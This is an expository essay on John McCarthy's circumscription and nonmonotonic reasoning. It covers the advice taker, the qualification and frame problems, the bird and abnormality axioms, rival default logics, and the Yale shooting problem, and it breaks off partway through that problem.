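# John McCarthy on circumscription, nonmonotonic reasoning and common sense

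## Why McCarthy thought a reasoning program must jump to conclusions

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American computer scientist, one of the founders of artificial intelligence and the inventor of the programming language Lisp. For most of his long career at Stanford, he worked on giving computers common sense. By this he meant knowledge of everyday things, such as what happens when somebody moves an object, what other people probably know or want, and how to find out a fact one lacks. He wanted to write this knowledge as sentences of mathematical logic and have a program reason from them.

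People constantly draw conclusions that their information does not guarantee, and drop them when they learn more. A reasoning program has to do this too, but ordinary logic does not allow it. Researchers call this nonmonotonic reasoning, and McCarthy devised circumscription as a way to do it within logic. Roughly, a program that circumscribes a property conjectures that nothing has the property except the things that must have it, given the program's facts. McCarthy published the method in 1980 and a revised version in 1986, but the problem behind it goes back to a talk he gave in 1958.

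### The advice taker

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) proposed a program called the advice taker. He gave the talk in November 1958 and later cited the paper as either 1959 or 1960. The program would store what it knew as sentences in a formal language, most likely a part of first-order logic, which is the standard logic for describing objects, their properties and their relations using "for all" and "there exists". A deduction routine would draw consequences from a selected list of these sentences. Whenever a consequence had the form of a command, the program would obey it and then start again from the new situation.

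In the worked example, McCarthy is at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The premises use a predicate, a symbol for a property or relation, to give locations: *at(I, desk)*, *at(desk, home)*, *at(car, home)*, *at(airport, county)*. Under two further rules, a person can walk between places at home, and a person in the car can drive between places in the county. From these and a few general principles about wanting and doing, the program should deduce *do(go(desk, car, walking))*, which means that it should walk from the desk to the car.

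The attraction of the advice taker was that a person could improve it just by telling it something, not that its planning was clever. Changing an ordinary program requires knowing how it works inside. McCarthy therefore defined a program as having common sense if it "automatically deduces for itself a sufficiently wide class of immediate ..." of what it is told and already knows.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, commenting on the talk, called the idea half-baked. He asked whether a taxi might be cheaper, whether one could cancel the flight, and where the argument included the time of departure. He thought McCarthy would have to make the deduction many orders of magnitude more complex for it to be sound. McCarthy answered that he wanted the logic to be faultless, but that nobody could guarantee the premises.

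The rule about driving has five conditions, and none of them concerns fuel, so the rule is false if read literally. Adding a condition about fuel wouldn't solve the problem, because someone could then point out another missing condition.

### Rowboats, and the limits of deduction

Nobody can finish listing the conditions for an action to succeed, a difficulty McCarthy later called the qualification problem. *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates it with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, a person needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Even if one adds conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, anyone can still think of another. *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) had already given a more absurd example, in which a critic demands an exception for a diesel boat whose exhaust stack is hit by a cow turd dropped by a passing hawk.

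McCarthy's solution was to leave the condition open, so that a boat can carry people across a river unless something prevents it. This rule suggests a plan and gives the program one definite thing to establish, that nothing prevents the crossing. McCarthy admitted that the rule looks empty, since it seems to amount to "the boat works unless it doesn't". No set of true facts about boats and rivers rules out every mishap, so the program has to assume that there is no obstacle when its facts give it no reason to believe in one. It has to abandon that assumption when somebody mentions a leak.

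Deduction does not allow that second step. Logicians call a logic monotonic when adding premises never removes a conclusion. In symbols, with *A ⊢ q* for "*q* has a proof from the premises *A*":

if *A ⊢ q* and *A ⊆ B*, then *B ⊢ q*.

A proof of *q* from *A* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is a premise in *A*, a logical axiom, or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier sentences. Every premise in *A* is also in *B*, so the same list is a proof of *q* from *B*.

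The same result follows from considering truth instead of proof. A model of a set of sentences is an interpretation that makes all of them true, and *A* entails *q* when *q* is true in every model of *A*. Every model of the larger set *B* is also a model of *A*, so *q* is true in every model of *B* too. McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, stressed that this result depends little on the details of any particular system. Better axioms or another ordinary inference rule will not change it.

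A related difficulty, the frame problem, is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. McCarthy wrote about actions in the situation calculus, a notation in which *result(e, s)* is the situation that follows when event *e* occurs in situation *s*. Suppose a person who has a telephone looks up a number in the phone book. To deduce that this person can now dial, the program needs a premise that looking up a number does not make telephones disappear. With *n* kinds of action and *m* facts that might change, it may need as many as *mn* such premises.

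McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969, and other people soon applied the name more broadly. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, his notes on an essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, McCarthy (1985) asked that the name be kept for the original, narrow problem and that the general problem of predicting the effects of actions and events be called something else. He had suspected since 1977 that the frame problem was a special case of the qualification problem, though he granted that nobody had fully reduced one to the other. The two are alike in that a fact persists unless something changes it, much as a boat floats unless something is wrong with it.

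### Missionaries, cannibals and an inventive dunce

McCarthy's fullest argument starts from an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals come to a river and find a rowboat that seats two. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. How can all six get across?

The computer scientist Saul Amarel had shown how to represent the puzzle for a machine with three digits, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000, and one solution takes eleven crossings: 331, 220, 321, 300, 311, 110, 221, 020, 031, 010, 021, 000. McCarthy was interested here in what entitles anyone to go from the English text to the three digits, not in finding the sequence, since a generally intelligent program would have to make that translation by itself.

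Even if someone translates the English text into first-order logic, Amarel's representation does not follow from it, for two reasons. The first is that the text leaves out common knowledge, such as the fact that rowing across a river does not change the number of missionaries, though such facts could conceivably be written down too.

McCarthy invented a conversation to illustrate the second reason. You pose the puzzle, and after some thought your listener proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. You ask what bridge he means, and he replies that "they don't say there isn't a bridge." The text indeed doesn't rule one out, so you exclude bridges, and he proposes a helicopter. You exclude helicopters, and he suggests a winged horse, or that the others hang on to the outside of the boat while two row. In exasperation you tell him the solution, but he objects that the boat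 might leak or have no oars. When you have dealt with those objections, he says that a sea monster might swim up the river and swallow the boat.

McCarthy calls the person who proposes crossing by a bridge an inventive dunce, but this person makes no deductive error. The sentences of the puzzle, together with everything true about rivers, have models that contain a bridge, so "There is no bridge" does not follow from them. Adding more facts about rivers would not change this, because real rivers do have bridges.

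Adding exclusions to the puzzle one at a time would never end. A blanket clause saying that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat would cover them all, but McCarthy regarded this as cheating. People solve the puzzle without any such clause, and the only version with no gaps might amount to Amarel's representation written out in English, which is what the solver had to find.

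Monotonicity raises another objection. If the longer statement entailed that there was no bridge, it would still entail this after somebody pointed to a bridge a mile upstream, and the solver would have a contradiction. The original text creates no such contradiction, so a sensible person who hears about the bridge can abandon Amarel's three-digit representation and use the bridge.

McCarthy proposed that the solver circumscribes: it conjectures that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the puzzle and from common knowledge. That disposes of the bridge, the helicopter and the horse. It seems to dispose of the oars too, since nobody mentioned them, and this is where the open condition on boats does its work. The solver circumscribes the things that might prevent the crossing, finds none that its facts require, and concludes that the boat will do. The price is having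 to count "something wrong with the boat" among the things that exist. (McCarthy also considered simply calling the bridge improbable, and thought this missed the point, because people settle on the normal reading before any such possibility occurs to them.)

How firmly the solver should hold its conclusion depends on whether it faces a puzzle or a real situation. By convention, a puzzle contains no objects beyond those mentioned or implied, so if the description doesn't imply a bridge, the solver can legitimately conclude that there is none. McCarthy said that in puzzles circumscription seems to be a rule of inference. If six people on a real river bank ask for help crossing, their description may be incomplete. The same step then yields a hypothesis, and it may be worth looking upstream for a bridge before anyone gets into the boat. In life, as McCarthy put it, circumscription is a rule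 of conjecture. A program could act on the conjecture at once or first look for facts that might contradict it, and circumscription doesn't determine which it should do.

The dialogue shows convincingly that deduction from the puzzle's text cannot justify the conclusions people draw. It does little to confirm the proposal that people reach them by something like circumscription, and McCarthy ran no experiments on puzzle solvers.

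### Minsky's attack

Marvin Minsky of MIT was to have designed the advice taker with McCarthy. By the early 1970s he opposed McCarthy in a dispute over whether an intelligent program should hold its knowledge as declarative sentences or as procedures. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) argued for organizing knowledge in "frames", stored patterns for familiar kinds of situations and objects, and ended with a widely read attack on logic.

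Minsky criticized logic partly for its monotonicity. Each added axiom means more theorems, he wrote, and none can disappear, so there is no direct way to tell a logical system what it should *not* conclude. In his example, one would like to tell a system not to cross a road if a car is coming, but it can hardly wait for a proof that no car is coming, because there usually isn't one. Adding facts about blind driveways and speeding drivers makes proof hopeless. He asked whether a system given a physics book's statement that intense fields bend light should consider the possibility of a mad scientist's invisible car. "We need to represent 'usually'!" he insisted. His other complaints included that logicians prize consistency, which no human thinker has ever achieved, and he concluded that logic is not flexible enough to serve as a basis for thinking.

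According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Minsky apparently wanted to discredit logic in AI, but McCarthy, as well as Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle, took his criticism as a challenge to build nonmonotonic logics. McCarthy's formalism and McDermott and Doyle's both appeared in 1980, as did a third by Raymond Reiter.

Minsky was not the first to discover this, though. *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Sandewall, 2006), a history by one of the participants, describes a program Sandewall wrote in 1967 with an operator called *unless*, for exceptions one can normally ignore, such as the ceiling falling down. The program accepted *unless(t)* when it had no recorded reason to believe *t*, and it kept track of its justifications so that it could retract conclusions later. Planner, a programming language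 by Carl Hewitt at MIT, had an operator that succeeded exactly when an attempted proof failed. Minsky knew Planner well, and wrote that it could do something pure logic could not, which was to try to prove that a car *is* coming and cross if the proof failed.

### What the jumps are for

The new formalisms did not satisfy Minsky. In his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, he extended the complaint to nonmonotonic logic, this time using the example that birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and any other exceptions one might think of. McCarthy began a reply in *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), and the bird example has recurred in the literature ever since.

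In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy (1984) listed seven uses of nonmonotonic reasoning for a workshop, and the first involves a contract. If you hire a builder to make a cage for your bird and he leaves off the top, you can refuse to pay, even if he tells the judge that you never said the bird could fly. But if the bird is a penguin and you complain that he wasted money on a top, the judge will side with him, because you should have said that the bird couldn't fly. The builder was right to conclude from what he knew that the cage needed a top, but learning that the bird was a penguin would have overturned that conclusion.

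McCarthy classed this as a convention of communication, which does not depend on most birds being able to fly. If most of the birds that people commissioned cages for were penguins, people following the convention would waste some words, but they would not be wrong. The same is true of a database whose users agree that certain relations hold only where the stored facts require it, and of a policy such as Doyle's "the meeting will be on Wednesday unless another decision is explicitly made".

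The other four uses are closer to guessing about the world. One is conjecture, as on the river bank. Another is a very streamlined way of handling probabilities when the numbers are unavailable. A third is reasoning from one's own ignorance, as in "If I had an elder brother, I'd know it". The last covers rough laws of everyday physics and psychology, such as that an object keeps moving in a straight line if nothing interferes, or that a person eats when hungry unless something prevents it. McCarthy thought seven uses were too many and hoped to condense the list. Because the uses differ, an objection to one, such as that a default misstates how many birds fly, may not apply to another.

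### Two claims

McCarthy held two views that are easy to confuse. He thought that any intelligent system must jump to conclusions and be able to retract them, and that formal logic was the way to build a system that does this.

In 1977, McCarthy agreed with people who felt that not all human reasoning is deduction, but he rejected their conclusion that mathematical logic is the wrong tool for telling a robot about the world. Circumscription is not deduction, but it works best alongside deduction, inside a logical framework.

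The first claim also applies to programs that don't contain logic. McCarthy observed that even when a program never manipulates sentences, we can often usefully describe it as believing certain things in certain states, and follow how those beliefs change. When we describe successful people and programs this way, we find that they jump to conclusions too. They have to because, as in the rowboat example, anything that acts on an incomplete description must treat countless unmentioned obstacles as absent.

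His reasons for the second claim were more practical. A fact stored as a sentence can serve many purposes, including ones its supplier never thought of, and the supplier need not know how the receiving program works. He did not think all knowledge had to be stored as sentences. In 1977 he wrote that a ballplayer's habit of keeping his eye on the ball belongs in the "program", but also in a sentence so that one player can pass the advice on. In 1990 he called logic "one path" to human-level AI and distinguished four levels at which a machine might use it, from using no logical sentences to drawing on a general store of common-sense facts available to any program. He said the fourth level was still a goal, more than thirty years after the advice taker.

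Minsky disputed the second claim. His own frames relied on default assignments, such as the features a chair is assumed to have until it turns out to lack them. A Planner program that steps off the kerb because it failed to prove a car is coming has also jumped to a conclusion, just like a person who assumes a rowboat will work.

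## How circumscription works

McCarthy's circumscription turns an informal idea, that the only things with a property are those that must have it, into a formula a program can use in a proof. Anyone can write the formula mechanically from a set of facts. The program adds it to those facts and then reasons by ordinary deduction.

### The rule of 1980

Suppose the program's facts form one long sentence of first-order logic in which the predicate *P* occurs. Call this sentence *A(P)*, and write *A(Φ)* for the same sentence with some other condition, Φ, in every place where *P* stood. McCarthy defined the circumscription of *P* in *A(P)* as

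[*A(Φ)* ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) ⊃ P(x))] ⊃ ∀x(P(x) ⊃ Φ(x)).

The symbol ∧ means "and", ⊃ means "if … then", and ∀x means "for every x". The first part, *A(Φ)*, means that Φ, like *P*, fits the facts. The second part means that everything satisfying Φ also satisfies *P*. If both hold, we may conclude that everything satisfying *P* also satisfies Φ, so Φ and *P* cover the same things. This means that no condition narrower than *P* fits the facts.

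The formula is a schema, which means that the reasoner can replace Φ with any condition the language can express, but must find a useful one.

McCarthy's first example has three blocks, called A, B and C (the block A has nothing to do with the *A* in *A(P)*). The facts are *isblock(A) ∧ isblock(B) ∧ isblock(C)*, and circumscribing *isblock* gives

[Φ(A) ∧ Φ(B) ∧ Φ(C) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) ⊃ isblock(x))] ⊃ ∀x(isblock(x) ⊃ Φ(x)).

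For Φ(x), choose "x is A, or x is B, or x is C". Block A satisfies this because A is A, and the same goes for B and C. Everything that satisfies it is a block, according to the facts. The whole left side is therefore true, and we can conclude

∀x(isblock(x) ⊃ (x = A ∨ x = B ∨ x = C)),

where ∨ means "or". There are no blocks except A, B and C.

If we add the fact that D is a block, the left side of the schema gains another part, Φ(D). Under the old choice of Φ, this would require D to be A, B or C, which the facts don't imply. We can therefore no longer derive the old conclusion, and the most we can derive is that the only blocks are A, B, C and D. Both arguments use only ordinary deduction. The conclusion can be lost because the schema depends on all the facts, so adding one changes the schema.

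If the program is told only that A *or* B is a block, it can fill the blank in the schema in two ways. With "x is A", the schema reduces to the statement that if A is a block, then A is the only block. With "x is B", it reduces to the same statement about B. Since at least one of them is a block, circumscription implies that either A or B is the only block, but doesn't determine which.

Given that 0 is a natural number and that the successor of any natural number is also a natural number, circumscribing "is a natural number" limits the natural numbers to 0 and whatever can be reached from it by repeatedly taking successors. This gives essentially the principle of mathematical induction. McCarthy noted that in such a case the schema works as an axiom and not merely as a conjecture.

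This method is called predicate circumscription. It generalizes the 1977 version, domain circumscription, in which we conjecture that the objects we know of are the only ones that exist. McCarthy recovered the older version by introducing a predicate *all*, restricting the facts to things that satisfy it, circumscribing it, and then adding that everything satisfies it.

### Minimal models

Circumscription can also be described in terms of models, the interpretations that make the facts true. One model is smaller than another if both have the same objects and the same interpretation of every predicate except *P*, and the things that satisfy *P* in the first are only some of those that satisfy it in the second. A model is minimal in *P* when no other model is smaller. In the example of A or B, where A and B are different objects, each minimal model has one block, which is A in some models and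 B in others.

McCarthy proved that every instance of the schema is true in every minimal model. Suppose a condition Φ makes the left side of the schema true in a minimal model. Then *A(Φ)* is true, and everything satisfying Φ also satisfies *P*. If the right side were false, something would satisfy *P* but not Φ. We could then build a new model by changing only *P*, so that it holds of exactly the things satisfying Φ. The facts would still be true, because *A(Φ)* was true in the original model. But the new model would be smaller than the original, which is impossible because the original is minimal.

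Whatever a program derives from the schema is true in all minimal models, but for some sets of facts, the schema can't yield every sentence that is true in all minimal models. The logician Martin Davis had pointed out that some sets of facts have no minimal models. Suppose the objects are the natural numbers, at least one of them satisfies *P*, and whenever a number satisfies *P*, the next one does too. Any set of numbers that fits these facts will still fit them after we remove its smallest member.

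### Minsky's birds

In his bird challenge of August 1982, Minsky also mentioned penguins and birds with casts on their wings, according to an early draft of McCarthy's reply. McCarthy tried to handle such exceptions with the 1980 rule but found he had to change it.

In McCarthy's first attempt, from the end of 1982, a bird can fly unless it is prevented from flying, and ostriches, penguins and the dead are prevented. The natural step is to circumscribe "prevented", so that as few things as possible satisfy it. But the 1980 rule keeps every other predicate fixed, including "can fly", and any bird that can't fly must be prevented. So the circumscription yields only that the prevented things are the ostriches, the penguins, the dead, and any birds that can't fly. We therefore can't tell whether a bird called Tweety is prevented unless we already know whether Tweety can fly.

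The remedy was to let "can fly" (McCarthy's word was "flap") vary too. We look for the smallest set of prevented things that fits the facts under at least one choice of fliers. We can then count every bird that isn't prevented as a flier, and the circular last item drops out.

McCarthy compared this with minimization in calculus, where one quantity is made as small as possible and some variables can change while the other parameters stay fixed. The published 1986 paper calls the new method formula circumscription because it can minimize any formula, not just a single predicate. The definition also explicitly says "for every predicate" instead of leaving a blank to be filled in. This makes it a sentence of second-order logic, in which "for all" can range over properties as well as objects. One advantage is that the result of one circumscription can be used as one of the facts in another.

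### Minimizing abnormality

In the 1986 paper, McCarthy replaced "prevented from flying" with a general predicate, *ab*, for "abnormal". Since everything is abnormal in some way, *ab* applies to an *aspect* of a thing and not to the thing itself. Otherwise, a bird that was abnormal because it couldn't fly would also no longer be presumed to have feathers. McCarthy conceded that aspects are unintuitive abstract objects and called them somewhat of a blemish on the theory.

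In the workshop draft of the paper, McCarthy worked through five axioms (¬ means "not"):

1. ∀x(¬ab(aspect1(x)) ⊃ ¬flies(x)). A thing doesn't fly unless it is abnormal in aspect 1.
2. ∀x(bird(x) ⊃ ab(aspect1(x))). Birds are abnormal in aspect 1.
3. ∀x(bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x)) ⊃ flies(x)). A bird flies unless it is abnormal in aspect 2.
4. ∀x(ostrich(x) ⊃ ab(aspect2(x))). Ostriches are abnormal in aspect 2.
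5. ∀x(ostrich(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect3(x)) ⊃ ¬flies(x)). An ostrich doesn't fly unless it is abnormal in aspect 3.

A further axiom keeps the aspects distinct. Axioms 2 and 4 each cancel a default that would otherwise apply. Axiom 4 only prevents the use of axiom 3 to conclude that ostriches fly. Axiom 5 is needed to conclude that they don't, and it allows for an ostrich that can fly for some unforeseen reason.

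We minimize *ab* and let *flies* vary with it, while *bird* and *ostrich* stay fixed. Writing *A(ab, flies)* for the conjunction of the five axioms, the circumscription is

A(ab, flies) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀flies′ {[A(ab′, flies′) ∧ ∀z(ab′(z) ⊃ ab(z))] ⊃ ∀z(ab(z) ≡ ab′(z))},

where ≡ means "if and only if". As in 1980, if some narrower *ab′* fits the axioms with a suitable choice of fliers, then *ab* is no wider than *ab′*.

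We have to find the right *ab′* and *flies′*. For *flies′*, McCarthy used what he called "wishful thinking" and chose exactly the birds that are not ostriches. For *ab′*, he chose aspect 1 of every bird and aspect 2 of every ostrich, and nothing else. These choices satisfy all five axioms. Axioms 2 and 4 require those aspects to be abnormal, so *ab′* is no wider than *ab*. Both conditions hold, so *ab* must equal *ab′*.

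The rest is deduction. Things that aren't birds are normal in aspect 1, so by axiom 1 they don't fly. Birds that aren't ostriches are normal in aspect 2, so by axiom 3 they fly. Ostriches are normal in aspect 3, and axiom 5 keeps them on the ground. Hence

∀x(flies(x) ≡ bird(x) ∧ ¬ostrich(x)).

The things that fly are exactly the birds that are not ostriches. This answers the point Minsky had pressed in his challenge by showing that a logical system can hold a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions. Adding penguins as an exception requires two more axioms like 4 and 5 and no changes to the existing ones.

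### What may vary

The result does not determine whether a particular bird flies. If a program knows only that Tweety is a bird, Tweety might be an ostrich, because the minimization held the set of ostriches fixed. To conclude that Tweety flies, the program must let *ostrich* vary too. Each ostrich adds an abnormality, so the minimization then excludes any ostriches the facts don't require, and the program can conclude that Tweety is not an ostrich and flies.

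Letting predicates vary can produce unwanted conclusions. The draft also has a longer set of axioms that covers penguins and canaries. If *bird* may vary but the species may not, it follows that the only birds are ostriches, penguins and canaries, since any other bird would be an unnecessary abnormality. If the species may vary as well, it follows that there are no birds, because axiom 2 makes every bird abnormal and abnormality can be eliminated only if there are none.

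If the facts include that Joe is an ostrich, the program will conclude that Joe does not fly, but it will still conclude that there are no other ostriches. McCarthy listed this among the unwanted conclusions. He suggested that asserting that ostriches exist might do no harm if only the ostriches present in the current situation could vary.

The example of Joe also raises a problem about names. The facts don't rule out that "Joe" and "Tweety" are two names for one bird, so in the 1982 version the program can conclude only that if Tweety is not Joe, Tweety flies. People assume that different names belong to different things unless they learn otherwise, and McCarthy wanted circumscription to supply this assumption too. Reiter and David Etherington had pointed out that circumscribing equality directly doesn't work. McCarthy instead made the names the objects of the theory, with a separate predicate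 for two names that denote the same thing. He admitted that this was incompatible with the other examples in his paper, whose variables range over ordinary objects.

Someone therefore has to decide what to minimize and what may vary, and a poor choice can lead to the conclusion that there are no birds. McCarthy didn't want to build this decision into the program, because the point of the advice taker was that people could improve it by telling it things. He proposed storing instructions such as *circumscribe(ab z; ab, flies, bird, ostrich, penguin)* in a separate "policy" database, though he called this idea somewhat unsatisfactory. The person who writes the policy still has to know which questions are open and which are settled, and knowing this is an important part of common sense.

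### Nixon, Tweety and priorities

Two defaults can also conflict. Reiter raised the case of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally are not. If each default has its own aspect of *ab*, Nixon must be abnormal either as a Quaker or as a Republican. Neither possibility involves less abnormality than the other, so circumscription leaves open whether he is a pacifist.

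This seems the right answer, though a modest one. McCarthy observed that one would reach the same conclusion without circumscribing anything, but he claimed that the method avoids a contradiction. A system that treats whatever it cannot prove as false would conclude both that Nixon is not a pacifist and that he is not a non-pacifist.

In Reiter's other example, a man by default lives in the city where his wife lives, and also by default in the city where his employer is. Suppose one man's wife lives in Vancouver and his employer is in Toronto. Under circumscription, it follows that he lives in one of the two cities, because living in a third would violate both defaults when violating one is enough. McCarthy granted that this might not be entirely satisfactory, because learning that a man's life is unusual in one of these ways makes it more likely to be unusual in both. He could avoid the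 conclusion by using a single aspect for both defaults, in which case nothing follows about where the man lives.

Tweety the canary caused more serious trouble. McCarthy had hoped for a very simple scheme, in which the general facts mention *ab*, the facts about a particular situation do not, and the program minimizes *ab* with every predicate free to vary. Nobody would then need to make a special choice for each problem. Shortly before the workshop deadline, he found a counterexample. Keep axioms 1 to 3, and add that a canary is a bird unless it is abnormal in aspect 3 and that Tweety is a canary. (The main text of the draft has "flies" where its closing notes have "bird", and the difficulty is the same.)

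Anyone would say that Tweety flies. But there are two ways to keep abnormality to a minimum:

- Tweety is a normal canary and hence a bird. Tweety is then abnormal in aspect 1, as all birds are, and flies.
- Tweety is an abnormal canary and not a bird. Tweety is then normal in aspect 1 and doesn't fly.

Each involves one abnormality that the other lacks, so neither is smaller, and circumscription leaves the question open. The evidence doesn't really conflict here, as it does in Nixon's case. Ordinary birds are all abnormal in aspect 1, yet the minimization counts that as no better than being an abnormal canary. Earlier in his draft, McCarthy says that Tweety flies even when all the predicates vary. But he also allows for canaries that are not birds, in case someone uses the word in its 1930s gangster-film sense, so his conclusion does not follow, because of the same ambiguity.

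The proposed solution was prioritized circumscription, which ranks the abnormalities. We compare two interpretations on the highest-priority abnormalities first, and go on to the next rank only if they agree on those. If aspect 3 has priority over aspect 1, the first option is preferred because it contains no abnormal canaries, so we conclude that Tweety is a bird and flies.

McCarthy expected prioritized circumscription to become the most natural and powerful form of the method. In 1982 he had hoped that one general rule, that preventing something always ranks above the thing itself, would settle all the priorities. By the workshop draft he wanted the priorities to follow from sentences in the database, but he had not worked out how to write those sentences. Setting priorities works in the Tweety example because a person who already knows the right answer can choose the ranking.

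### The cost of a jump

People draw conclusions about birds instantly, but reaching them by circumscription takes work, because the circumscription is a second-order formula and no proof procedure is complete for second-order logic. In some cases the formula is equivalent to a first-order one, and McCarthy called these cases collapsible. Vladimir Lifschitz, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of circumscription, proved that a first-order equivalent exists for a certain class of axioms without functions. None exists for the natural numbers.

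McCarthy checked the 21-step bird proof with EKL, an interactive theorem prover by Jussi Ketonen. EKL could not circumscribe anything itself, so in step 4 McCarthy assumed the circumscription formula. In steps 5 and 6 he typed in his choices for *flies′* and *ab′*, and most of the remaining steps verify that they work. McCarthy said that the exercise exposed bugs in his axioms, but that the reasoning would have to become much more automatic before the technique was practical. At the time, no reasoning or problem-solving program used circumscription.

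Later work measured the difficulty in the simplest setting, propositional logic, where the facts are combinations of finitely many true-or-false statements. To decide whether *q* follows, a program must check, for every model of the facts in which *q* is false, whether there is a smaller model that disqualifies it. Ordinary deduction only requires searching for a model in which *q* is false. Eiter and Gottlob (1993), in *Propositional Circumscription and Extended Closed-World Reasoning Are PI-P2-Complete*, proved that the problem is among the hardest in the class Π₂ᴾ, which contains the questions with this "for every … there is" form. No algorithm can solve all cases in polynomial time unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable. Whether P = NP is an open question, and the theorem does not establish how much time the hard cases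 need.

Circumscription appears to be computationally harder in the worst case than the deduction it supplements, which is awkward for a method meant to capture snap judgements. But worst cases need not be typical, and restricting the language can help. In *The Complexity of Closed World Reasoning and Circumscription*, Cadoli and Lenzerini identified which fragments of propositional logic make this kind of reasoning tractable. More recently, in *Querying Circumscribed Description Logic Knowledge Bases*, Lutz, Manière and Nolte studied how much harder reasoning becomes when circumscription is added to description logics, the restricted languages behind the web ontology standard OWL 2, which have no nonmonotonic features.

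## Rival formalisms and the Yale shooting problem

McCarthy's 1980 paper appeared in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as papers on two other nonmonotonic systems, Raymond Reiter's default logic and the nonmonotonic logic of Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle. The systems differ in when they let a program draw a conclusion that its premises don't guarantee. In 1986 McDermott and Steve Hanks, both at Yale, tested all three on a very short story about a shooting, and none could predict that the victim would die.

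### Inferring from a missing proof

Reiter added a new kind of inference rule, called a default, to first-order logic. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, give this example:

prof(x) : teaches(x) / teaches(x).

The rule means that if x is a professor, and it is consistent to assume that x teaches, we may conclude that x teaches. A program given only the fact that Jones is a professor will conclude that she teaches. If it is also given the facts that Jones chairs her department and that chairs don't teach, the assumption that she teaches contradicts those facts, so the program can't use the rule.

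A default can be used only if its assumption is consistent with the program's other beliefs, but those beliefs depend on which defaults have been used. Reiter dealt with this circularity by starting from a guess, a candidate set of beliefs E. He kept only the defaults whose assumptions are consistent with E, then derived everything that follows from the facts, using those defaults as ordinary rules. If the result is exactly E, Reiter called E an extension. When we know only that Jones is a professor, that fact and its logical consequences are not an extension, because the default adds "Jones teaches". The set becomes an extension once we include that sentence and its consequences.

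A set of defaults can have more than one extension, or none. If "chairs don't teach" is only a default, Jones the chair teaches in one extension and doesn't teach in another, and a cautious program will accept only what is in both. There is no extension if the only rule lets us conclude *a* when it is consistent to assume *not a*. If we leave *a* out, the rule adds it, but once *a* is in, the rule no longer applies and nothing supports *a*.

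McDermott and Doyle wrote the consistency test into the sentences of the logic, using an operator M that means "it is consistent that". The rule about Jones becomes *prof(Jones) ∧ M teaches(Jones) ⊃ teaches(Jones)*. Their defaults are therefore sentences in the language, whereas Reiter's are not.

In circumscription, conclusions depend on what is true in the minimal models, not on the absence of a proof. This can yield more than a default does. Suppose we have McCarthy's three blocks, A, B and C, and a default that lets us assume of anything that it is not a block. Brewka and colleagues treat a default with a variable as shorthand for its instances, one for each name in the language. If D is another name, we can conclude that D is not a block, but we can't derive the general statement that A, B and C are the only blocks, which McCarthy got from his schema.

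The rival formalisms also had advantages. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) developed a complete proof theory for a very large class of common defaults and showed how to connect it to a theorem prover, although no algorithm can establish all the consequences of full first-order default logic. In *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, McDermott and Doyle (1978) proved that the propositional version of their logic is decidable. They also related the logic to truth maintenance systems, programs that record the reasons for their beliefs so that they can revise them.

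McCarthy compared the systems in an *Addendum* (1979) to his paper. He thought they solved somewhat different, overlapping problems and that each had its uses. But he called the other two "incompletely formal", because their reasoning refers directly to models and nobody had yet formalized that part. Circumscription doesn't change the rules of logic, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, McCarthy and his followers could skip questions about the foundations of a new logic and concentrate on writing down common-sense facts. It also meant that they had to trace any wrong conclusion to the axioms or to the choice of what to minimize.

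### Four axioms and a gun

The frame problem seemed an obvious use for all three systems. In *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), Reiter had compared it with reading an airline schedule. If the schedule shows no direct flight from Vancouver to New York, we assume there isn't one, so nobody has to list the flights that don't exist. Similarly, we can assume that painting a box leaves a nearby cube where it was, unless we can deduce otherwise. McCarthy's version used the abnormality predicate, under which a fact persists through an event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

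In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), Hanks and McDermott complained that logicians studied the technical properties of these systems while other researchers used defaults informally, and that hardly anyone checked whether the logics gave the intended answers. Their test is now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a living person, whom later writers call Fred.

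Let *holds(f, s)* mean that fact *f* is true in situation *s*, and let *ab(f, e, s)* mean that *f* is abnormal with respect to event *e* in situation *s*. With the predicate renamed, the axioms are:

1. holds(alive, S0). Fred is alive at the start.
2. ∀s holds(loaded, result(load, s)). After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. ∀s [holds(loaded, s) ⊃ ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s))]. Shooting with a loaded gun is abnormal with respect to staying alive, and leaves Fred dead.
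4. ∀f ∀e ∀s [holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) ⊃ holds(f, result(e, s))]. Facts persist through events unless they are abnormal.

S1 is the situation after loading, S2 the situation after the wait, and S3 the situation after the shot. Without circumscription, we can deduce that Fred is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1, but not whether Fred is alive in S2 or whether the gun is loaded in S2. We therefore minimize *ab*.

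Reasoning forward in time gives the model everyone expects. Nothing forces us to count loading as abnormal for Fred's being alive, so we assume that it isn't, and by axiom 4 he is alive in S1. The gun is loaded in S1 by axiom 2. We also assume that the wait is normal, so in S2 he is still alive and the gun is still loaded. By axiom 3, *ab(alive, shoot, S2)* must then hold, and Fred is dead in S3.

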